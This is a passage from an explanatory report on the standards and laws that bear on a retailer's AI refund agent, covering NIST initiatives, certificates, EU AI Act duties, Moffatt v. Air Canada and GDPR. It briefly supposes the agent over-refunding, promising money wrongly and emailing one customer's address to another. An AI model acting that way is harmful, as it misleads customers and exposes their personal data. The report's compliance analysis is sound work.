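The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more technical questions. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on agents' security and identity. The same month, another part of NIST proposed a project on how an organisation can identify an agent, give it limited authority to act on someone's behalf, and log what it does. The retailer faced this problem when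 the refund tool had to verify that the agent was acting for Maria.

NIST is also developing overlays for AI systems. An overlay is a set of controls selected from NIST's large catalogue of security controls and adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's plan, first published in August 2025, includes one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together. A company that already uses the catalogue will probably find an overlay more practical than a new set of principles, because its auditors know how to check the controls.

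Private certificates are also becoming available. Desai describes a joint offering of SOC 2, an established examination in which accountants review a company's controls, and AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of agents. Such a certificate could help the retailer choose a supplier, but it can't show whether the refund agent interprets the retailer's own returns policy correctly.

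### Rules for the refund agent

Most of these rules do not apply to the refund agent. SB 53, the EU code and the White House Accord cover the company that makes the model, and they are mainly about catastrophes. That company's published reports may help the retailer compare models, but they won't include how often a model refunds too much. Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers, and the bank guidance would not cover the agent even if the retailer were a bank.

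If the retailer has customers in the EU, parts of the AI Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to ensure that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the amendments to the Act did not delay this duty. The retailer should put the notice in the website's code instead of the agent's prompt, where a later edit could remove it. The retailer must also take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the amendments softened.

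The agent's replies may also fall under a duty to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. The grace period until 2 December 2026 was only for systems on the market before August, so an agent launched in November would not qualify. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the transparency duties and on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The retailer's lawyers should check these guidelines before sign-off.

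The retailer also needs to check each new tool against the high-risk list, ideally during the tool's design review. The list covers instalment decisions, for example. It also covers monitoring and evaluating workers, which would include letting the agent rate the performance of the supervisors who review its refunds.

Ordinary law matters more for this agent than most AI-specific law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but it suggests a harm the policy gate can't prevent. If the agent promises David $300 and the gate blocks the payment, the retailer may still owe him the money. Testers should therefore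 count wrong promises as well as wrong payments.

If the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to the retailer, it is a personal data breach for the agent to email one customer's address to another. The retailer must record the breach and, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The duty to report applies even if the month's harmful actions stay within the five that the sign-off allows. The retailer's stop procedure should therefore include a call to whoever handles privacy.
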